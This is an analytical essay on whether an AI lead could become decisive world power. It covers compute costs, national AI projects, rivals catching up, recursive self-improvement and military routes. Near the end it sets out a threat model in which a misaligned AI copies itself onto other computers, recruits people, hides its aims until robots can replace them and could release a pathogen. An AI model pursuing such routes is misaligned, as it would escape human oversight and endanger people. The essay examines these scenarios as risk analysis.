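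The contributor called this a "hardware overshoot" and put the chance of something like it above 5%, but thought a slower takeoff, limited by hardware, was more likely. The main warning sign would be a new algorithm that matches the best results on a well-studied problem with 100 to 1,000 times less compute. Experts would also be able to see how it generalises, and major institutions would spend heavily on scaling it up. Another contributor doubted that the winners would benefit, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make such a system do what its owners want, so it would probably kill them too.

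In this story, the agency wins because it keeps quiet and because a few weeks' progress happens to give it more power than several countries' armed forces. Hardware doesn't decide the race, since everyone knows the method within days and at least three organisations have strong versions within weeks.

One actor could also struggle to gain and keep a lead whether the decisive system is cheap or expensive. Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, so a method that needed 100 to 1,000 times less compute could match it for between $490,000 and $4.9 million. Thousands of companies and universities could pay that, so the inventor would stay ahead only while nobody else knew the method. If the decisive system costs hundreds of billions of dollars, very few can afford it, but chip makers, power companies and foreign governments will notice an order that size, and the equipment will take years to arrive.

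An actor could avoid both problems if it already owned huge data centres and discovered the cheap method in secret. It wouldn't have to buy anything that rivals could notice.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a project to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much compute such a project could gather. It assumes that the government would pool private companies' AI hardware and spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4%, or about $122 billion.

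They assume 80% of the money buys hardware. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s in the first year, and 30% more in each later year. After three years, the project's chips have a combined peak speed of about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Using an 8-bit number format doubles that speed. If the chips run for 100 days at 40% of the doubled speed, they perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

A second calculation extrapolates Nvidia's sales and gives the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which Berg and Ho think could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4.

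The two calculations agree because US spending on AI hardware was already on course to average about $230 billion a year. The government would mostly take over purchases companies would have made anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and put it about a year ahead, which is half of the two-year gain they expect overall. Pooling would also take chips away from American rivals, but not from foreign ones.

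Electricity might be harder to get than Berg and Ho suggest. They estimate that the project would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. By their figures for an H100 server, 27 million actual H100s would draw about 38 GW at full load. Their estimate is lower because newer chips do the same work with less power, and because they assume the chips run at 40% of capacity. But a chip can keep drawing power while it waits for data, so 7.4 GW may be too low.

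Epoch AI found that the latest US power stations over 3 GW took around five years to build. Berg and Ho expect a government to move faster, since it could use emergency powers to put its own orders first and take electricity from existing plants. They also point to 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that companies were already planning to install in 2027.

The two-year lead depends on how fast other developers' training compute grows. In its older study, Epoch AI assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year and reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. At the more recent rate of fivefold a year, starting from Grok 4, an ordinary developer would reach that level in spring 2029, which would cut the national project's lead to about 15 months.

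A two-year lead in compute would also give the project less than a two-year lead in ability. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimates, better methods and fivefold yearly growth in compute contribute about equally to what leading models can do. If rivals had equally good methods, the project would be only about one year ahead in ability. That figure is rough because nobody knows precisely how much models gain from compute, but the lead in ability would fairly clearly be shorter than the lead in compute. A project that bought chips and neglected research would waste much of its advantage.

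Berg and Ho mention several things that could slow the project down. Developers usually do trial runs before a much larger training run, and money can't do much to shorten them. This may be why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more staff effort than OpenAI had expected. A war over Taiwan might be the most likely trigger for a national project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips just when the government wanted them. A sudden surge in demand could also push up prices. The 2027 date assumes that three years of spending began in 2025, so a project that started later would finish later.

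### What companies already spend

In 2026 the four largest buyers of data centres are spending far more than Berg and Ho's project would. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the plans that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft announced in October and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Berg and Ho's project, at $244 billion a year, would take about three years to spend that much. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion. Together the four firms spend $1 billion, the sum Jones imagined, about every half day. Some of their money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but a government that spent $244 billion a year would still be just one large customer among several.

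SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, wants to build something on its own that is larger than the national project. It had 1.4 GW of computing capacity in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the investment blog Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that the company has since raised its target for the end of 2027 to at least 13 GW. Adding that much in about a year would be extraordinary. The AI division lost $3.73 billion in the first half of 2026. SpaceX also rents out a lot of its capacity, and one customer, probably Anthropic, paid it about $1.52 billion in the second quarter.

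Its rivals have large plans too. The Decoder lists at least 18 GW in OpenAI's announced deals and about 8.5 GW in Anthropic's. Some of this capacity may never be built, and the deals have no common deadline. But if even half of it is built, several companies will have hardware on the scale of a national project, and none will have gained much of a lead by buying it.

An actor with unlimited money would still have to find enough chips. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) identifies chips and memory as the physical limits on SpaceX's expansion. When supply is fixed, a buyer can gain a lead only by getting chips that would otherwise have gone to its rivals. A government could order suppliers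 to redirect the chips, whereas a company would have to outbid other buyers.

Shareholders also limit how much companies can spend. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had a cash shortfall of $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. After the results came out, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value. Spending will probably still keep rising. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. But a company that tried to spend several times as much as its rivals would struggle to find investors to pay for it.

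### How quickly rivals catch up

If the decisive method is cheap, the inventor's advantage depends on how long they can stay ahead of people who copy it. Epoch AI has measured how long each model led its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the top place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

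These figures make companies' leads look shorter than they were, because the new top model often came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led for 194 days between them. On Epoch AI's list, OpenAI models also held the top place for 161 days in a row from June to November 2025. A company can therefore lead for half a year while its individual models each lead for a couple of months. But the leads were often tiny. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

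Other groups follow some months behind. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. This estimate counts an open model as caught up if it might plausibly be as good as the older closed one. Requiring a higher score increases the gap to six months. Epoch AI also finds an average gap of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results for particular skills and for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

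| Models | Measure | Time behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | general ability | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight | cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight | reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Chinese | general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Able to run on a consumer graphics card | general ability | a year or less |

Public tests may make the followers look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more of their training at the public ones. A single release can also make the followers look closer than they are. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that ten weeks later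 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key tests. But in October the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still six to seven months behind, which is within Amodei's range.

All these gaps measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two times are equal only if both improve at the same pace. Open models were about 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index in early 2026. A follower that gains 14 points a year, as the leaders recently have, needs about seven months to make up 8 points. If it gains only 10 a year, it needs nearly ten months, and the leaders will have moved further ahead by then. If the leader's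 own models speed up its research, the follower could need much longer than the historical gap suggests.

### How secrets get out

Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and outsiders can work out a lot from what companies publish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics with only limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 needed, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

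Just knowing that something works also lets rivals put their money and best people on it. They were slow to do this after GPT-3 but much faster after o1. SemiAnalysis concludes that "nothing stays secret forever". It thinks the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others then work out how it did it.

Rivals can also distil the leader's model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics contest, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6% and one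 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

Theft would save a rival even more work. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief wouldn't need to know how the developer had trained the model or pay for the training. They would still need chips to run it, so theft would help a rival government much more than a group with ten H100s. The thief also might not know how to build the next version.

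Epoch AI doubts that any of the legal or semi-legal methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, combined. Even if a rival understood a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep working during those months. Large laboratories also hire from small ones and read their papers. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Copying therefore makes it hard to keep an ability exclusive, but doesn't necessarily let the copiers overtake the leader.

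### Who gains when methods improve

An ability can spread quickly while the same companies stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues point out that a better method lets more people afford a given level of performance (the "access effect") and gives everyone more performance for the same budget (the "performance effect").

The table gives an example with invented numbers. One company spends a hundred times as much as another. Some important ability requires 1,000 units of effective compute, which is spending multiplied by the efficiency of the method.

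| Efficiency of the method | Large spender | Small spender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The large spender has the ability from the start, and the small one gets it once efficiency has improved a hundredfold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that takes about two and a half years. The large spender then no longer has a monopoly on this ability, but its own effective compute has also grown a hundredfold, so it still has a hundred times as much as its rival.

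How much that lead matters depends on what extra performance is worth. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, where further improvement had little practical use once programs got more than 99% right, and small developers could catch up with the leaders. In competitions where the winner takes most of the reward, such as high-speed share trading, a tiny advantage can be valuable while it lasts. If new abilities appear at sharp thresholds, the largest investors may briefly be the only ones who have them.

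This simple version of the model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time and keeps spending the same amount. Pilz and colleagues admit that neither is true. The largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others, and they employ many talented researchers who may discover methods that the company keeps secret. If the large spender in the table keeps a hundredfold improvement to itself, it has 100,000 units while its rival still has 10. The ratio between them rises from 100 to 10,000, even though neither has bought more chips.

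The most plausible way for one actor to gain a large lead suddenly is for a big laboratory to make a breakthrough and keep it secret, because it would have both the method and the chips to use it. The lone inventor in Byrnes's scenario has only a few chips, and a national project may have no special method. However, a hundredfold improvement would be larger than the 77-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the transformer, which Google published instead of hiding.

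### Leads that outsiders can't see

The leads in Epoch AI's records run from one public release to the next, so they can miss time that a company spends using a model privately. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in September, and a rival finishes and releases an equally good one in October. The records would show a lead of one month, although the first company was nine months ahead. If both had held their models back for eight months, the records would be right, because release dates mislead only when some developers wait longer than others.

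Leading companies sometimes wait before releasing a model publicly. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs ahead of its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that a model can have a large effect before most people, including most competitors, can use it, though it doesn't prove that Mythos found all the vulnerabilities.

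Holding a model back can lengthen a lead as well as hide it. Rivals can't train on the model's answers without seeing them, and if they don't know that a new method works, they have no special reason to look for it.

But a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue from selling it, and several of the biggest spenders are running short of cash. Its competitors may win its customers with weaker products. A government doesn't need sales, so it could keep a model secret for longer, as long as nobody leaked or stole it.

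Anthropic told the public about Mythos before releasing it, as OpenAI did with Astra's mathematical results. We know about these delays because the companies chose to announce them, so we can infer little from them about how long a laboratory could stay ahead if it deliberately kept silent. Outsiders can estimate an upper limit on the size of a secret training run by counting chip sales and watching power supplies, but they have no similar way to detect a secret method.

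## Would a lead become decisive power?

An actor that finds a much better method and keeps it secret may gain a lead that nobody else can see. To dominate the world, it would still have to turn that lead into power before its rivals caught up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position the leading actor would need to reach. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes a 2014 definition, which requires a lead in technology and other respects big enough for "complete world domination".

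Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a lead of a few months could be enough to give one actor decisive power. This depends on how far AI improves in those months. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, the follower's systems are always nearly as good. If it takes two weeks, the leader has finished before the follower starts. *The polarity problem* similarly compares how quickly the first powerful system gathers power with how long the next one takes to appear.

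Bostrom thought that AI would probably improve fast once it got that far. He takes a system's rate of improvement to be the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. At what he calls the crossover, the AI starts to contribute more of that effort than people do, and each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide, calls this argument one of the most controversial in Bostrom's book and disagrees with it. Katja Grace pointed out in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is then presumably improving about as fast, so the first project to cross over would probably have close rivals.

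In the same discussion, one commenter thought the United States could have used its atomic bombs to dominate the world in the years after 1945, when no other country had them. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, a great deal of its army and most of its manufacturing to the German invasion, so losing a few cities would not have defeated it. The American monopoly, which lasted four years, is the closest thing we have to a test of Bostrom's idea, but it is inconclusive because the United States never tried to use it to conquer anyone.

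### A lead without a jump

One project might gain decisive power even without a sudden leap in AI. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, he thinks the Germany of 1939 would have beaten all the countries of 1910 combined. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress would take between four months and three years, and technology projects often have leads that long. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage at more than 30%, even if progress was gradual.

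In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies keep their discoveries to themselves while using everyone else's published work. The leader then has access to more ideas than any rival, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He didn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

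Some of his numbers don't fit together. He says that if the lead shrank to six months, it would still be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would be like 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for six months to count as thirty years.

The historical comparison is also shaky. One reader objected that a German army sent back to 1910 would run out of fuel because the economy couldn't have supplied it. The reader also cited Afghanistan, where the United States had a weapons lead of more than a decade and still failed politically. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have overrun western Europe first and then reorganised its industry.

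A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo found a worse problem himself. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover ten a year, so they need three years to catch up. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the rivals discover 100 a year and catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to build up 300 secret ideas, which it can't do if it produces only a small part of the world's research.

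Kokotajlo decided that his central argument was wrong, and that leads tend to get shorter, measured in time, when many groups share in the progress. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably get a decisive advantage. There is also some doubt about whether a lead in time or a lead in ideas matters more. If power depends on how many ideas ahead an actor is, 30 secret ideas may be worth as much as before, even if rivals will have them in four months. Kokotajlo conceded this was possible.

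### How many copies can a cluster run?

A company that has just trained a model owns enough hardware to run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. If the chips run as efficiently as they did during training, they can therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on in the same amount of time.

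For example, suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips can then generate 45 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. If one copy needs ten tokens a second to work as fast as a person, the company can run 520,000 copies. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 2.2 million people with 40-hour weeks. The size of the model doesn't change the number of copies, because a larger model needs more chips to train as well as to run.

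The real number would be lower. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, and at a quarter of the efficiency, the company could run 130,000 copies. If the model also needs a hundred tokens of private reasoning for each useful one, that falls to 1,300, fewer than the number of employees at many companies. So the number of copies of the first AGI that a company could run depends heavily on how much reasoning it needs.

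AI Impacts doesn't think easy copying could give anyone a sudden lead, because new software usually replaces something only slightly worse, as in its example of the audio player. A leader with half a million excellent AI workers would probably face rivals with half a million slightly worse ones.

This reply is convincing if slightly worse workers are nearly as useful, but they might not be. When a single mistake can ruin a long task, a small difference in accuracy per step could make one workforce several times more productive than the other.

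### AI that improves AI

The copies would matter most if they could do AI research. The leader could then use its better models to build even better ones, and its lead might grow without anyone buying more chips.

Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on a race between two effects. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But as researchers use up the easy ideas, each further improvement takes more work. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes

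2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, which means that each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency. Below 1, progress slows down even though AI systems are doing all the work. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months |
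| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months |

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude from past research that the loop could overcome the growing difficulty once AI systems can do all of AI research. According to their estimates, as summarised in Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), software improvements have recently had the same effect as doubling compute about every six months. Automated research might make this progress three to six times as fast, so that each doubling would take one or two months.

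A short lead would be much more valuable if software efficiency doubled every month. Three months of progress would then make the same chips eight times as useful, compared with about 1.4 times at present. This follows from the initial speed-up alone. Whether progress then accelerates further depends on r.

The loop can't continue forever, because software will eventually be about as efficient as it can be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, models the distance to that limit. It also accounts for the fact that a thousand researchers working side by side don't make progress a thousand times as fast as one.

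Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a software feedback loop from two hardware loops, in which AI improves chip technology or helps produce more chips, in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note they describe as rough. The hardware loops should be slower to start because somebody has to build or refit factories, but they could keep progress going if software improvements ran out.

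### Do experiments need more chips?

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and five days of waiting for results. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over five days, so research is only about twice as fast.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If an improvement halves the waiting time, the same project takes about two and a half days. Each round of progress could shorten the next round of experiments, so progress could keep accelerating despite the shortage.

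This works if findings from small experiments hold for large systems. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that they sometimes don't, since much of the transformer's advantage appeared only with more compute. A laboratory that tried thousands of ideas in small experiments might miss the ones that matter most, or have to test each promising idea at a scale where its chips can run only a few experiments at once. Nobody has yet automated AI research while holding the number of chips fixed, so the effect is hard to estimate.

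AI Impacts has a more general reason for doubt, which is that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast or far enough to take over. It would want a specific reason to expect this loop to be different, such as measurements of how strongly its parts affect one another.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* attempts that kind of measurement. It traces each route by which better AI leads to better AI, and multiplies the strengths of the steps along it. For example, suppose that 10% better AI raises research output by 5%, and that 10% more research output makes AI 8% better. The strengths are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. A 10% improvement then leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total improvement of about 17% before the effect dies out. If the product were 1 or more, each round would be at least as large as the one before.

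Its rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops were not strong enough in September 2026 to sustain an acceleration, but were getting stronger. That fits Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024 even though programmers now rely on AI tools much more. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still help the leader. In the example, the leader's 10% improvement grows to 17%. But its rivals get a similar bonus from their own models, so the loop widens the gap only if the leader's models are noticeably better at research.

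### When a head start makes one side rich

Sytsma's report examines whether an early lead in AI would fade or would make one economy permanently richer than another, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. The report's model compares two groups of countries, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AGI can do any work a person can. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Some versions also track the gap in other capital, such as machinery.

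When there is enough hardware, the gap in AI quality (x) and the gap in use (z) change as follows:

dx/dt = a·x + b·z
dz/dt = c·x + d·z

Both gaps are logarithms, so x = 0.5 means the leader's AI is about 1.65 times as good. The number a measures how a quality lead changes by itself. It is negative if the lead fades because the follower learns from the leader, and positive if the lead grows because better AI helps to build better AI. The number b measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages people to use more of it. The number d is always negative, because followers eventually adopt what leaders use.

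Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so both gaps tend to close. If b and c are both 0.1, the lead disappears. If they are both 0.9, it grows without limit, because use improves the technology faster than the follower can copy it. A lead grows if a is positive or b·c is greater than a·d, so one side's lead could keep growing even if AI never improved itself.

The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware. If hardware is scarce, this lets it use more AI, learn more and earn even more. Scarcity slows the leader down at first, but it can protect its lead, since a poorer follower can't afford the hardware to catch up.

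Nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a temporary head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Between 20% and 24% of the runs ended in convergence, and in 39% to 62% the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investors responded. To get that far ahead from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all twenty years.

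Self-reinforcing AI progress occurred in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Runs with such progress reached the gap in about ten years on average, sooner than those without it.

These percentages mostly reflect the choice of ranges and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive. Every positive draw makes the lead grow, so more than 60% of the runs were going to diverge regardless of the other inputs. The top of the range represents a world where AI has automated AI research, only the leader has that AI, and a quarter of the resulting speed-up is assumed to stay out of the follower's reach.

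Separating the runs shows how much this matters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 should have had a positive a, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached the hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 did (about 5%). Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI progress will reinforce itself in this way should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, not 39% to 62%. With even odds, the figure is about 42%. These numbers also depend on Sytsma's other ranges, including the one for how strongly people learn from using AI, for which there is no good historical evidence.

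The report also tests what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest option combines tight controls on chips with other measures to stop the leader expanding its hardware. At medium strength, these measures prevented 68% of hundredfold gaps when progress was not self-reinforcing, but only 6% when it was. Acting earlier helped. In the model, the follower can use these measures, but a country that is behind in AI may not control the supply of chips.

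### Can one country outgrow the rest?

An actor a hundred times as rich as others would not necessarily be able to coerce them. Sytsma says this explicitly about economic advantages of this kind, and leaves open how such an advantage might turn into military or political power.

Sytsma cites an argument by Davidson that faster growth could give one side dominance in practice through economic size alone. A country that produced most of the world's output could outspend any alliance of other countries on weapons, and might not need to fight.

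The table shows how long this takes if one actor's output grows by 30% a year and everyone else's by 3%. The growth rates are invented.

| Starting share of world output | Years until it equals the rest of the world |
|---|---|
| 25% | 5 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 0.001% | 49 |

A large country could therefore overtake the combined output of the rest of the world in a few years, whereas a company with a thousandth of a percent of world output would need half a century at the same growth rate. This also requires the rest of the world to keep growing slowly. If others get similar AI after three years, the large country will have increased its share of world output from 25% to about 40%, which would give it a lot of power but not control of the world.

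Christiano made a similar point about small projects in the 2014 discussion. If a team with a $1 billion budget became a thousand times more productive, it would be worth about $1 trillion a year, still less than the world's armed forces. If it became ten thousand times more productive, it would have a modest share of world output. He thought the main exception was a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If everyone abruptly realised that AI research mattered more than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of the resources that mattered.

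### The military case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks new weapons could make a lead decisive much sooner. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour a race rarely use Bostrom's term, but that Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei describe similar ideas.

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq in military technology. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to act like a billion tireless scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the coalition's, as might a lead of a few months if AI improved fast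 enough.

The example shows what better weapons can do to an army in the open. It is less relevant to a war between great powers, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had years to build its equipment before the war began. Aschenbrenner has an answer to both problems. He expects AI to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors.

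An attacker would need extraordinary confidence to try to destroy all of a rival's missile submarines. Suppose the rival has ten and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. There is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives and fires. Few governments would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing their largest cities. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation, so it might not know whether its real chance against each submarine was 99% or 80%. An AI system that cared little about human deaths might take the risk more readily.

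### Factories, allies and sabotage

Some routes to power need much more equipment than others. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking which actors could use a given route, what materials it requires, how long the actor would have to control the AI, and how others could stop it. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a biological weapon requires a laboratory, but a cyberattack requires only a computer. Hacking is therefore one of the few routes that could be quick enough if a lead lasts just a few weeks. It might shut down an enemy's communications or power supply for a time, but occupying a country or keeping it disarmed takes people or machines on the ground.

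A new chip plant takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, according to Sytsma's sources. An AI system could design a better missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to find the materials, make the machine tools and test the result. Very capable AI might shorten all of these steps, especially if it could direct existing factories. Until then, the leader would depend on foreign suppliers. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and a rival that couldn't match American AI might still be able to cut off that supply.

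Weaker countries could also form an alliance against the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they would share AI research successfully, because he thinks such research depends on small numbers of gifted people talking face to face. An alliance large enough to outdo the leader would also struggle to keep secrets. But its members could share money, chips and armed forces without sharing every idea, as allies have done in many wars, and they could deter conquest without building the best AI.

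Rivals may try to stop the leader before it gains a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no one else has anything similar. A government that believes this has a strong reason to interfere while it still can. It could hack the leader's training runs, sabotage the power supply or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. Openly seeking a lead therefore becomes more dangerous as it becomes more plausible that a lead would bring decisive power. The threat of interference alone might persuade the leader to slow down or share what it has.

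IAPS also points out that what matters is the size of the gap between countries, since there is no finishing line at which the first to arrive takes power. If Chinese systems always remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its position. This makes threats hard to use, because a rival has to guess when a gap is about to become too large. It may start a war over an ordinary commercial product if it strikes too early, but may be too late if it waits. The rival might get no warning at all if the leader makes a breakthrough in method using chips it already owns.

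### A state, a company, a few people or an AI

A powerful state is best placed to turn a lead into domination, because it already has an army, a tax system and a large economy. Christiano disagreed with Kokotajlo about companies, but accepted that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily.

A company that has the models and the chips is still subject to a government with soldiers. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's. Kokotajlo imagined a subtler route, in which a company uses AI for lobbying and political campaigns to gain control of the government instead of fighting it. This would take longer than a cyberattack but wouldn't require new weapons.

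A small group inside a government or company could try to take over an institution that was already powerful, rather than outgrow its rivals. In the past, coups have needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If AI systems operated the weapons, watched the population and did the paperwork, whoever instructed them might need far fewer people. The danger would depend less on how far the country was ahead of its rivals than on how much it had handed over to AI, and on whether one person could change the instructions without anyone noticing. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks whether a rogue employee could succeed with only a few hours of control. That seems unlikely in a country that has barely automated its armed forces, and less unlikely in one that has automated most of them.

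Kokotajlo worries most about an AI system acting for itself. He thought that people who built an obedient AI might well choose not to take over the world, but that an AI with other aims might try to. Such a system could start with no money, territory or weapons, but could copy itself onto other computers and persuade people to help. In the 2014 reading group, one commenter compared this with the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had brought deadly diseases and gained many more fighters from local rebellions. Kokotajlo thought these local allies made the comparison stronger, because an AI could also advise one side in a human conflict and end up in charge of it.

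The AI would still need people to make chips, supply electricity and repair its hardware until robots could do that work. This would give it a reason to hide its aims and give people some chance to stop it. To rule, the AI would have to keep an economy going, but it could kill enormous numbers of people by releasing a pathogen even if it had no way to do their work.

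## Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Governments or companies that pause AI development to prevent a sudden jump might cause one. If developers stop training larger models for several years while chip makers keep improving and selling chips, developers will have the hardware for a much larger model as soon as training resumes. Opponents of a pause often cite this hardware overhang.

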